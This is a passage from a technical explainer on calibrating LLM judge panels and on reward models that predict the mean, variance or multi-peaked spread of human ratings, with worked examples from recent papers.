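Part of a panel's spread arises because some judges give higher scores on average than others. Suppose the fifth judge gives completions an average of 2, while the other four each average 4. Subtracting each judge's own average turns A's scores into 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and B's into 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1. B's variance falls from 2.56 to 0.64, while A's stays at 0.16. With λ = 0.5, B now scores higher, at 0.28 against A's 0.12. B also now has the higher lower confidence bound, while A still has the higher minimum.

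Differences in harshness can also hide disagreement. If a judge that averages 2 and a judge that averages 4 both give a completion a 3, the raw variance is zero, even though that score is above average for the first judge and below average for the second.

Judges also differ in how much of the scale they use, so a developer can divide by each judge's standard deviation too:

calibrated score = (score − judge's mean) / judge's standard deviation

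*Agents-as-Peers* (2026), in which 12 models score one another's answers, uses this correction to check its combined scores. The correction needs no human ratings, but the judges should all score the same answers. Otherwise, a judge that happened to see bad answers would look harsh.

*LLM Judges as Raters* measured these habits with 12 judges and 977 Portuguese school essays marked from 0 to 1,000. The judges' average scores ranged from 189 points below the human scores to 30 points above. Their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation alone would not have revealed these differences in harshness. We can use the study's variance estimates to break down the spread of a panel that scores each essay once. About 42% comes from constant differences in harshness, 19% from noise between repeated calls, and 36% from judges' reactions to particular essays, the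 part that could reflect human disagreement. The small remainder comes from judges' reactions to the essay topics.

Centring makes the judges comparable with each other but doesn't match them to people. For that, a developer needs some human-scored examples. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) fits a line for each judge:

human score = a + b × judge's score + error

The offset a corrects harshness or leniency, and the slope b stretches or shrinks the scale. For an unreliable judge, the fitted slope is close to zero, so its calibrated scores all move towards the human average. This improves the mean, but it also lowers the panel's variance on every completion, including the disputed ones.

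A straight line fails if a judge's harshness depends on quality. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, all the judges grew harsher as the essays improved in two of four English essay sets, while a third set showed the opposite trend. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses isotonic calibration, which fits any curve that never falls as the judge's score rises. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing exam markers:

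log[P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = quality − severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold for c

This method estimates each judge's severity and each text's quality together. It also accounts for the limits of the scale, since even a harsh judge can't give a score below 1.

Calibration removes only some of the error. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, with 100 human-scored essays, subtracting each judge's offset reduced the typical error from 191 to 160 points, and fitting a line reduced it to 154. Calibrating on ten essays reduced it to 167. Developers also have to recalibrate when they update a judge, since moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points.

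### Learning how to combine the judges

All the rules so far are formulas that a developer chooses in advance. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, train a small network to combine the judges instead. Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each produce a distribution over the possible scores. The network reads these distributions and gives each judge a weight w_j that depends on the example. JudgeMoE then combines the probabilities p_j(s) that the judges give to each score s:

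combined probability of s ∝ exp[(1/T) × sum of w_j log p_j(s)]

This is a weighted geometric mean, and setting T = 0.7 sharpens the combined distribution. The final score is the mean of that distribution. Training adjusts the network to bring this score close to a human score.

A geometric mean favours scores that all the judges consider possible, so the combined distribution can greatly understate how much they disagree. Suppose four judges put 0.96 on "5" for answer B and 0.01 on each other score, while the fifth puts 0.96 on "1" and 0.01 on each of the others. A simple average of the distributions gives "1" a probability of 20% and has a variance of 2.60. With equal weights, JudgeMoE's formula gives "1" a probability of about 2% and has a variance of 0.37.

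The researchers tested JudgeMoE on summaries, dialogue, reasoning, helpfulness and translation, and measured the rank correlation between its scores and human scores. They counted each pairing of a dataset with a score scale as one test.

| Method | Mean rank correlation, first 10 tests |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean with equal weights | 0.304 |
| Fixed weights that allow for shared errors | 0.341 |
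| Best single judge in each test | 0.341 |
| JudgeMoE | 0.383 |

Only the gain over equal weights was statistically clear. After six more tests, JudgeMoE beat the best single judge by an average of 0.039 and came out ahead in 12 of 16 tests (one-sided p = 0.009). This comparison is demanding because the best judge could differ from test to test. But several tests share data, so they aren't fully independent. The lead over fixed weights (0.025) remained uncertain.

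JudgeMoE did worse than the best single judge on TopicalChat, a dialogue dataset, at both score scales. On translations scored from 1 to 5, its correlation was only 0.038. Retraining with only the best two judges raised this to 0.165, above the best single judge's 0.141. Adding a strong specialist didn't necessarily help. On translations scored from 1 to 10, the translation metric COMET had a correlation of 0.433 alone, but a JudgeMoE panel that included it had only 0.162.

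Much of the benefit may not require the full distributions. Versions of the network given only the judges' printed scores reached 0.263, and adding the mean of each distribution raised this to 0.367. Adding further summaries of the probabilities raised it to 0.378, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Liu, James and colleagues used one human score per item as the target and did not study disagreement between annotators, so their results concern the accuracy of the combined score, not its variance.

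## How does a reward model learn a mean and a variance?

Panel methods call several judges for every completion they score. A distributional reward model needs only one pass through one model, because it learns during training to predict the spread as well as the score. The usual design takes a language model, removes the layer that predicts words, and attaches two small output layers, or heads. One outputs a mean μ and the other a variance σ². Together they define a normal distribution of rewards, so researchers call this a Gaussian reward model. For a comparison, it predicts the probability that a reward drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn from B's:

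P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same role as the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula. Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is 0.84. If the means are 1 and 0.5 and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 64% of the time. Raising both standard deviations to 3 lowers this to 55%.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proposed such models to deal with hidden context. By this they mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what instructions they followed, or a lapse of judgment.

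Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and value a paragraph on the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, at 0 and a paragraph on essay writing at 1. The other 20% are low-income students, who value the grant paragraph at 10 and the essay paragraph at 1. The grant paragraph is worth more on average (2 against 1), but the essay paragraph wins 80% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model gives it the higher reward. The result would be the same if the grant paragraph were worth 1,000 to low-income students, because a comparison records only which paragraph won.

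Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating another answer. Borda count is also a voting rule, which gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. Voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule, and so can raters who want to influence a reward model.

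The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. But the paper proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, and this limit also applies to the means of a distributional model.

The variance was therefore meant as a warning, to flag answers whose value depends on something the model can't see. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that it doesn't represent uncertainty from limited data, and would remain even with infinite data. They train the model by minimising −log P(A preferred to B) over comparisons in which A won. (They also tried a version without the normal distribution, which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of rewards.)

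In a first test, the answers were numbers between 0 and 1. The simulated raters all agreed on the value of answers below 0.8. Above that, half of them valued an answer at twice its number and half valued it at zero. The model correctly gave high variances only to the answers above 0.8.

The second test used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The researchers trained models without telling them which criterion applied, then calculated

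r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average predicted variance)

A low r² means that hidden context accounts for much of the variation. The r² was 0.89 for a Gaussian model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for one trained only on harmlessness, and 0.53 for one trained on both. So the predicted spread grew when the researchers mixed the two criteria. This is good evidence that the method can detect a conflict between instructions. Such a conflict is a cruder kind of hidden context than differences in taste between people who follow the same instructions.

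The variance also helped with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher than the safe one in 25.1% of cases, and the Gaussian model's means did so in 30.5%. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% point of their distributions, μ − 2.33σ (a lower confidence bound with k = 2.33), reduced the rate to 20.3%. This works here because harmful responses score well on one criterion and badly on the other, which gives them a high variance.

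### From wins to grades of preference

Training on wins and losses provides no direct information about the variances when raters split evenly on a pair. The best fit then makes the two means equal, and the formula gives 50% whatever the variances are.

Zhang and colleagues address this in their Mean-Var (KL) model by using the strength of each preference. The difference between the two rewards, r_A − r_B, has a normal distribution with mean μ_A − μ_B. They divide its range at fixed thresholds:

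- above 1.5, A is significantly better
- from 0.5 to 1.5, A is slightly better
- between −0.5 and 0.5, the two are tied

The thresholds for B are the same with a minus sign. This is equivalent to rounding the difference to a whole number, where 0 means a tie, 1 a slight preference and anything larger a significant preference.

The predicted share of raters who give each label is the share of the distribution in that label's range. With means of 1 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1, the difference has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The upper threshold is 0.71 standard deviations above the mean, so 24% of the distribution lies above it. The table compares this case with two even splits.

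| Predicted label | Means 1 and 0.5, both SDs 1 | Equal means, both SDs 0.5 | Equal means, both SDs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 24% | 2% | 30% |
| A slightly better | 26% | 22% | 13% |
| Tie | 26% | 52% | 14% |
| B slightly better | 16% | 22% | 13% |
| B significantly better | 8% | 2% | 30% |

In the last two columns, A and B have equal predicted win rates. Most raters are close to indifferent in the first of these columns, while most feel strongly in the second. A model can therefore learn a variance from graded labels even when the votes are evenly split.

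The loss is the KL divergence between the raters' labels and these predictions:

loss = sum over labels of (share of raters) × log(share of raters / predicted probability)

Suppose two raters find A significantly better and two find B significantly better. The loss is 3.38 for the predictions in the middle column and 0.52 for those in the last, so training raises the variances. (These figures leave out a small adjustment. To avoid probabilities of zero, Zhang and colleagues add 0.05 to each prediction and rescale, which keeps every prediction between 4% and 84%.)

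The model also has to allow for raters judging both answers by the same taste. A rater who dislikes long answers will give low marks to two long answers and call them a tie, even if each divides the public. If the model treated the two rewards as independent, it could explain such a tie only by lowering the variances. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a correlation ρ, which changes the variance of the difference to

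σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

They set ρ to the share of raters who called a tie, multiplied by a constant η, which they choose from 0, 0.5 and 1 using separate data. If half the raters call a tie and η is 1, then ρ is 0.5, and the difference between two rewards with standard deviations of 1 has a variance of 1 instead of 2. This correction uses the labels the model is learning to predict, so it is available only in training. On new pairs, they use only the means and variances.

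The standard deviations aren't quite those of a normal distribution, because Zhang and colleagues replaced Φ with the logistic function to make training more stable. The logistic curve is flatter, so without rescaling it would change the five probabilities in the first column to 33%, 17%, 17%, 13% and 20%.

The graded model picked the raters' preferred completion in 66.4% of MultiPref judgments, about the same as a Bradley-Terry model (66.3% when trained on majority votes). A Gaussian model trained with Siththaranjan and colleagues' win-or-lose loss did so in only 53.3%. The graded model differs from it in both the loss and the correlation, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. The graded model was also better at identifying contested pairs, though far from reliable.

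### What comparisons can't determine

If a developer doubles every mean and every standard deviation, the fraction inside Φ stays the same, and so does every predicted win rate. For example, means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 2 give the same 64% as means of 1 and 0.5 with standard deviations of 1. Adding the same constant to every mean also leaves the win rates unchanged. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable because different parameter values fit all possible data equally well.

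A variance of 4 from such a model therefore has no meaning on its own, and a developer can't compare it with a variance of 4 from another model. A variance penalty is also unsafe, because its effect depends on the scale. The scale doesn't affect the order of the completions by variance, r², or the ranking by a lower confidence bound.

Graded labels determine the scale of the means and standard deviations, because the thresholds stay at 0.5 and 1.5. In the first column of the table, doubling both would lower the predicted share of ties from 26% to 13%. But labels on a single pair determine only the variance of the difference, not the variance of each answer. With no correlation, variances of 1 and 1 predict the same labels as 0.2 and 1.8. The model has to learn which answer is divisive from other pairs that contain similar answers.

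Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add information about single answers. Each answer gets two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, which record whether its reward exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. This sorts answers into bad, normal and good. Under the Gaussian model, the probability of exceeding a threshold is

q = Φ((μ − τ) / σ)

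Two thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns. If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer exceeds the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so σ must be 2 and μ must be 1.

Fang and colleagues train on comparisons and anchors together, and prove that the estimated means and standard deviations approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. The error shrinks at the rate n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the size of the smaller dataset, α measures how smooth the true functions are, and d is the number of features that describe an answer. This is the best rate possible without stronger assumptions, but it can be very slow. With α = 2 and only ten features, halving the error takes 128 times as much data. Language models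 describe a text with thousands of features, so the theorem is of little practical help in deciding how many anchors to collect.

In simulations where the researchers knew the true standard deviations, only the model with anchors recovered them. They also trained small Llama models on four real preference datasets. The table shows how often the 3-billion-parameter models chose the better answer on the benchmark RewardBench.

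| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian, no anchors | Gaussian with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 71.7% | 73.2% | 78.4% to 82.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9% to 83.8% |

The ranges cover three sources of anchors. Half the anchors were enough for most of the gain. But on a second benchmark, PPE-P, one of the anchored models scored 58.2%, below the 59.3% scored by the Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref.

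The gains probably come more from extra information than from fixing the scale. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant can't change which answer scores higher, so it can't change accuracy. Fang and colleagues also report that the predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated without anchors and less so with them, and rescaling can't change a correlation either. The anchors came from a strong external reward model or from one of two DeepSeek models acting as a judge, so they gave the anchored models information that the others lacked.

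The source of the anchors also affects what the variance means. The proof requires the probability that an answer exceeds each threshold, which one could estimate by asking many people. In the experiments on real data, each answer had only one external score, and the researchers set the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of those scores. A fixed score is always above a threshold or always below it, so a flexible enough model could fit these anchors by placing each mean in the right range and shrinking the standard deviation towards zero. The comparisons work against this because they include several raters' votes, but the anchors contain no information about how much people disagree.

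### Separating label noise from ignorance

Lou and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by training on scores instead of comparisons. Their Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each attribute. For one attribute with a score R, the loss is, apart from a constant,

log σ + (R − μ)² / (2σ²)

A large σ makes errors cheaper but costs more through the first term. If several raters' scores for one completion have mean m and variance v, the average loss is

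log σ + (v + (m − μ)²) / (2σ²)

The loss is lowest when the predicted mean μ equals the mean of the scores, m, and the predicted variance σ² equals their variance, v. From scores of 1, 1, 5 and 5, the model learns a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, while scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3 give the same mean but push the variance towards zero. An ordinary regression model can't distinguish these cases because it predicts only the mean.

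Lou and colleagues also tried sampling a reward from the distribution and minimising its squared distance from the score. The expected loss is (μ − R)² + σ², so training always pushes σ down, and in practice it fell to about 0.01. This version was more accurate on RewardBench, at 92.9% against 91.7% for the first loss, so a developer choosing by benchmark accuracy would pick the model with the useless variance.

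Even the better loss can learn how much raters disagree only if it sees their separate scores. Lou and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2, whose public version at the time combined each completion's ratings into one score per attribute. The variance v within a completion was therefore missing from the data. For a group of completions that the model can't tell apart, the law of total variance gives

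σ² = average variance of the scores within a completion + variance of the mean scores between completions

With combined scores, only the second term remains. It measures the model's error in predicting the combined score. This error may be large because the raters disagreed or because the text is hard to assess.

Lou and colleagues treat the head's variance as aleatoric uncertainty. To measure epistemic uncertainty separately, they train three URMs with different random seeds (an ensemble they call URME) and take the largest gap between the models' rewards for a completion.

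Their own test shows that the division is imperfect. They compared ordinary chat prompts with multiplication problems, which they expected to be unfamiliar to the reward models. The gaps between models grew on the multiplication problems, as intended, but so did the variances from the heads. The paper lists three of these problems with correct answers, such as 233 × 6,124 = 1,426,892. Anyone who checked the answers would agree on them, so the larger variances can't reflect human disagreement.

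Both measures helped find unreliable rewards. On 2,000 held-out prompts, accuracy was higher once the researchers removed those with high uncertainty. But a high variance can predict errors without tracking human disagreement. URM's total uncertainty is also hard to interpret because it adds the attributes' variances equally, while the reward weights the attributes. Uncertainty about an attribute that barely affects the reward therefore counts as much as uncertainty about helpfulness.

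### When the labels come from a judge panel

A developer can train the same head on scores from a judge panel. Suppose five judges give an answer 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1. If each score is a separate training example, the loss is lowest when the head predicts the panel's mean of 4.2 and variance of 2.56. Judges that compare answers could similarly supply graded preferences for Zhang and colleagues' loss. After training, the reward model can estimate the panel's mean and variance for new completions without calling any judge.

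The head can estimate the panel's variance better than a single set of five scores, which gives only a rough estimate, because it averages over many similar completions. But averaging doesn't remove anything that affects the panel consistently. Subtracting each judge's average score before training would remove differences in how harshly the judges score, but the head would still learn the noise between repeated calls to the same judge as part of the spread.

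The law of total variance still applies, with judges in place of raters. The head learns the average disagreement among the judges plus whatever it can't predict about their mean score. Neither term includes human ratings, so if all five judges give a 4 to an answer that divides people, their scores contain no disagreement for the head to learn.

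## How can a reward model represent opinions that split into groups?

Suppose eight people rate two completions from 1 to 5. The first gets 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 4, and the second gets 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 5. Both sets of ratings have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, so a Gaussian reward model would learn the same output for both. But the first completion splits the raters into two equal groups, while six of the eight agree that the second is average.

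To preserve this difference, a reward model needs an output that can have more than one peak. Researchers have tried four such outputs for single answers: probabilities for each rating, quantiles, mixtures of Gaussians and samples from a diffusion model. They have also trained sets of complete reward functions.

### A probability for each rating

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 that outputs five probabilities, one for each rating from 1 to 5. The loss, the same KL divergence they use for their Gaussian model, is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the share of raters who gave each rating, so the classifier can in principle learn either set of eight ratings. Training requires separate ratings from several people for each answer, which HelpSteer2 provides.

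The classifier's reward is its expected rating. Zhang and colleagues measure how divisive an answer is by multiplying the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5. This product is 0 for the answer with 2s and 4s and 0.016 (1/8 × 1/8) for the one that most raters call average. The measure therefore misses a split between moderate ratings, although the five probabilities show it. It still identified contested HelpSteer2 pairs better than their Gaussian model did.

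The loss also ignores how far apart the ratings are. Suppose 90% of raters give a 5 and 10% give a 4. Two classifiers each predict 90% for "5" and 1% for "4", but one puts the remaining 9% on "3" and the other puts it on "1". Both have a loss of 0.23, although predicting a 1 is a much worse mistake than predicting a 3.

*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with an optimal transport loss, which multiplies the amount of probability that must be moved by the distance it moves. Moving 9% from "3" to "4" gives a loss of 0.09, while moving it from "1" to "4" gives 0.27.

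Li and colleagues' model uses six categories that combine helpfulness and harm, and the distance between two categories is the difference between their rewards. "Helpful but harmful" and "unhelpful but harmless" both have a reward of −1, so the model isn't penalized for confusing them, even though people who choose them object to different things. Li and colleagues also lacked real crowd data, so they had a commercial language model play various personas and rate the answers.

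### Quantiles

A quantile is the value below which a given share of the ratings lies. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, predicts 19 of them, at 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%. For a quantile level τ, a prediction q and an observed score y, the pinball loss is

- τ × (y − q) if y is at or above q
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

At τ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 for predicting one point too low and 0.1 for predicting one point too high. This favors a higher q, and the average loss is lowest when 90% of the scores lie below q.

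The quantiles distinguish the two sets of ratings. For the answer rated 2s and 4s, they are 2 up to the 45% level and 4 from the 55% level. For the other answer, they are 1 at 5% and 10%, 3 from 15% to 85%, and 5 at 90% and 95%.

Dorka fits a separate linear layer for each quantile of each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and honesty, on features from a frozen language model. Because the layers don't constrain each other, the predicted 30% quantile can be higher than the 35% quantile, which is impossible in a real distribution. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) criticise the method for these crossings and for unstable tails. Sorting the predictions would remove the crossings, but the extreme quantiles would still depend on a few unusual scores.

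A second network reads the prompt and gives each attribute a weight. Dorka then averages the attributes' quantiles level by level, using those weights. He calls the result a mixture distribution, but averaging quantiles isn't the same as mixing distributions, and it can hide or invent camps:

- Everyone rates an answer 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. With equal weights, every combined quantile is 0.5. If half the readers care only about helpfulness and half only about safety, the output hides a deep split.
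- Half the readers rate an answer 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the other half do the reverse. Each reader's average is 0.5, but the combined quantiles are 0 in the lower half and 1 in the upper half.

The model scored 91.2% on RewardBench, against 90.8% for ArmoRM, which uses the same attributes but predicts one number for each. Dorka suspects his model handles conflicting annotations better. His experiments don't test this, and he leaves to future work the question of training on conflicting labels for the same answer.

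### Mixtures of Gaussians

A mixture of Gaussians adds up several bell curves, each with its own mean, standard deviation and weight. Two narrow curves at 2 and 4 with equal weights would describe the divided raters. *PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) attaches several such curves, called experts, to a frozen language model. A router sets their weights based on the prompt and, if available, a description of what the user wants.

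The experts first learn from comparisons. For a winning answer w and a losing answer l, each expert predicts

P(w preferred to l) = logistic((μ_w − μ_l) / √(1 + 0.39(σ_w² + σ_l²)))

The loss is −log of the average of these probabilities over the experts. If one expert already predicts the label, another that firmly prefers the losing answer gets only a small update, so the experts can keep opposite preferences and specialise. Training raises an expert's σ when the expert prefers the losing answer, and a large σ weakens the update to that expert's means. PRISM keeps σ between 0.3 and 5. For the same prediction error, an expert at the upper limit gets about 23% of the update it would get at the lower limit.

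Zhou and colleagues then freeze the experts and train the router. At this stage, they predict a comparison by averaging over every pairing of experts, including those in which one expert scores A and another scores B. They argue that several criteria may apply to a prompt at once and that averaging this way makes training smoother. But it can also predict disagreement when the experts agree. Suppose one expert scores A at 5 and B at 4, while another scores A at 2 and B at 1, so both score A higher. With equal weights and σ at 0.3, the formula gives A only about a 75% chance of being preferred, because it includes the case in which A gets a 2 and B gets a 4.

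The distance between peaks is also poorly determined. The first stage leaves the zero point of each expert's rewards arbitrary, as in any model trained only on comparisons. The second stage can't correct this because the experts are frozen while the router learns to combine them. Two peaks may therefore be far apart only because their experts have different zero points.

Zhou and colleagues interpret differences between experts as differences in preference, and the spread within each expert as epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* does the reverse, treating differences between models as the epistemic part. PRISM's σ also rises when labels conflict, and more data won't remove a conflict between tastes, so it is doubtful that σ should be called epistemic.

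The training data contain one preference per pair and include RPR, a synthetic dataset in which the preferred answer changes with the stated criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour. On RPR, the experts split into groups whose scores were negatively correlated with each other. Zhou and colleagues named the experts after the attributes on which they performed best, so these groups correspond to criteria built into the dataset, not to groups of raters.

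### Samples from a diffusion model

Wang and colleagues object that all these outputs limit the shape of the reward distribution in advance. A Gaussian has one peak, a classifier has fixed levels and a quantile model has a fixed grid. Their diffusion reward model instead turns noise into sample rewards, the same way image generators turn noise into pictures.

A frozen language model with 8 billion parameters first converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, the embedding. During training, the researchers mix a known score r with random noise ε:

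noisy score = √a × r + √(1 − a) × ε

The value of a ranges from near 1 (almost no noise) to near 0 (almost pure noise). A small network receives the noisy score, the noise level and the embedding, and learns to predict ε by minimising the squared error.

To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise in each of ten steps, which leaves one sampled reward. Suppose half of the similar answers in the training data scored 2 and half scored 4. While the noise is high, the network's best estimate of the score is near 3. As the noise falls, the network moves each sample towards the nearer of the two scores, so about half the samples end at 2 and half at 4.

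Wang and colleagues draw 32 samples per answer and usually average them. Using 32 samples instead of one raised their main model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 56.5% to 65.6%. The large encoder runs only once per answer, however many samples are drawn. But 32 samples represent small groups only roughly, since an opinion with 5% of the probability would be missing from all of them 19% of the time.

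The sampling procedure also distorts the learned distribution. At each step, the network predicts the noise with and without the embedding, and the sampler multiplies the difference by 7. A multiplier of 1 would produce samples that approximately follow the learned distribution, but 7 exaggerates whatever distinguishes this answer from others. The peaks therefore depend partly on the multiplier, which is unrelated to the raters.

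The model has two versions. One learns from 569,000 examples, each with scores for some of 19 attributes. The other learns from 273,000 comparisons, which contain no scores, so the researchers assign +0.5 to each winner and −0.5 to each loser. They also add a Bradley-Terry loss to keep the winner's score above the loser's. If the network can't predict whether an answer won or lost, the denoising loss trains it to put peaks at +0.5 and −0.5, even if every rater agreed on the winner.

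### Keeping several complete reward functions

All these models describe one answer at a time, so they leave out how each person's ratings of different answers are related. Suppose half the public rates answer A at 2 and half at 4, while half rates answer B at 3 and half at 5. If the people who gave A a 4 gave B a 5, everyone prefers B. If they gave B a 3 instead, half the public prefers A and half prefers B. The distributions for A and B are identical in both cases.

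A set of complete reward functions can represent the difference, because each function ranks all the answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each function a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The set is perfectly pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the total weight of the functions that prefer A equals the share of people who prefer A. If 70% of people prefer A, functions with a total weight of 0.7 must prefer it too. For an imperfect set, they define

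error = average over prompts and pairs of (weight preferring A − share of people preferring A)²

A small set of reward functions can keep the error small. Suppose we draw k people at random and use each person's preferences as a reward function. If a share p of the public prefers A, the share in the sample has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average squared error over all possible draws is therefore at most 1/(4k), and at least one draw must do as well as the average. So 25 functions can achieve a squared error of 0.01, a typical gap of ten percentage points, however large the public is.

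This argument shows that a good set exists but not how to find it, because nobody observes a person's complete reward function. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfect set is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case), even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

They use a practical shortcut that needs only vote shares, not the identities of the raters. They train a first reward model to predict the shares, train the next model on the remaining error, and then recalculate all the weights. Suppose three of four raters prefer A, and the first model scores A higher than B. With only this model in the set, A gets 100% of the vote instead of 75%, an error of −0.25. They train the second model to bring logistic(r_A − r_B) as close as possible to −0.25. The logistic function can't go below 0, so training pushes this model to score B higher. With weights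 of 0.75 and 0.25, the two models match the raters' vote.

Halpern and colleagues trained eight models on each of four datasets, which averaged 3.5 to 10 votes per pair. On new prompts, two to four models were often enough to beat the lowest error that any single reward function could achieve. That limit assumes that a single function always predicts 100% of the votes for the answer it prefers, so its error on a 2–2 split is 0.25. A Bradley-Terry model can predict 50% instead, so the comparison doesn't show that several functions predict vote shares better than one such model. The comparison is more relevant to a developer who trains a separate language model on each function, because each language model will mostly learn its function's ranking.

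The functions did differ. On MultiPref, their rankings of 100 completions had correlations between −0.33 and 0.69 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings). A set could match the votes and still contain a function that most people would find extreme. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing outliers has a limited effect on calibration, but their definition of an outlier gives little protection against such functions on contested data, because an outlier must disagree with people more than twice as often as the best possible function. On MultiPref, the majority side averages 63% of the votes, so even the best function disagrees with a random rater about 37% of the time. Only a function that disagrees more than about 74% of the time could count as an outlier.

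### Do several peaks show groups of people?

Several peaks can reflect disagreement about an answer only if the training data contain several opinions of the same item. The methods differ in this respect:

| Method | Training labels for each item |
|---|---|
| Five-level classifier | Three to five people's ratings |
| Six-category classifier | Ratings from several simulated personas |
| Quantile model | One score per labelled attribute |
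| Mixture of Gaussians | One preference per pair |
| Diffusion model, from scores | One score per labelled attribute |
| Diffusion model, from comparisons | One preference per pair, converted to ±0.5 |
| Pairwise calibration | Several votes per pair (from AI models in one dataset) |

With one label per item, peaks can come from differences between similar items. For example, a dataset might include 100 answers to arithmetic problems, 50 correct ones scored 5 and 50 wrong ones scored 1, and nobody would dispute any of these scores. If the embeddings don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, the model learns to predict peaks at 1 and 5 for all 100. The quantile, mixture and diffusion models are especially prone to this because their language models are frozen, so training can't make the embeddings distinguish such answers.

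Yes-or-no labels make the problem worse. The quantile and diffusion models both train on a dataset that labels each answer safe or unsafe. When the label is uncertain, a flexible model's best prediction has one peak at each end. When Wang and colleagues compared their diffusion model with repeated human ratings, the model still predicted several peaks for 37.6% of the answers on which raters differed by at most one point.

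Collecting several ratings per item solves this problem but doesn't show that the peaks are distinct groups of people. If ten people rate two answers and each answer gets five 2s and five 4s, the counts are the same whether the same five people gave both sets of 2s or the raters divided differently each time. Some raters may also have moved between peaks by chance, as Ghafouri and colleagues' inconsistent raters did.

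Vote shares also can't reveal the groups. Suppose half the public ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. The public then splits 50–50 on every pair. The same happens if half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the public in the second. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many populations fit the same shares, and they don't claim to recover the real groups. Their training method can also combine different dissenters' objections in one function. If some raters object to long answers and others to unsafe ones, the second model may learn both objections, even if no single person holds both.

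To find groups, a researcher needs to know who gave each rating and have enough ratings from each person to check whether the same people keep agreeing with each other on new answers.

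## What would it take to validate ensemble variance against human ratings?

To find out whether a panel's variance reflects human disagreement, a researcher needs people and judges to score the same completions, and then has to compare the two spreads. Both spreads are noisy, and both depend on how good the completion is, so a careless comparison can mislead in either direction. A sound study follows these steps:

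1. Define the population of raters and the question they answer.
2. Collect independent ratings of each completion.
3. Fix the judges, their prompts and their settings.
4. Choose the measure of match and the result that would count as failure.
5. Compare the panel with people and with simple baselines.
6. Repeat the test on new prompts and on completions from new models.

The researcher should finish steps 3 and 4 before seeing any human ratings. Otherwise they may be tempted to change the prompts, judges and measures until some combination happens to match the ratings.

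### The people, the question and the panel

How much raters disagree depends on who they are. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) analysed DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14 among the 30 White raters and 0.25 among the 22 Latinx raters, so a panel that matches one group's spread may not match the other's.

Disagreement also depends on the wording of the question. In the ChaosNLI dataset, 100 people judged whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or does neither. The instructions didn't specify whether the text and the statement refer to the same thing, and *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) traces part of the disagreement to that omission. The question "Which answer is better?" is similarly ambiguous, because each rater has to choose a criterion.

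Judges should answer the same question as the raters. Ni and colleagues gave their models the human annotators' guidelines, but also told them to consider possible disagreement, and in some runs asked what share of people would say yes. This tests how well a model predicts people's answers. Ensemble variance comes from the judges' own answers, so it needs a separate test.

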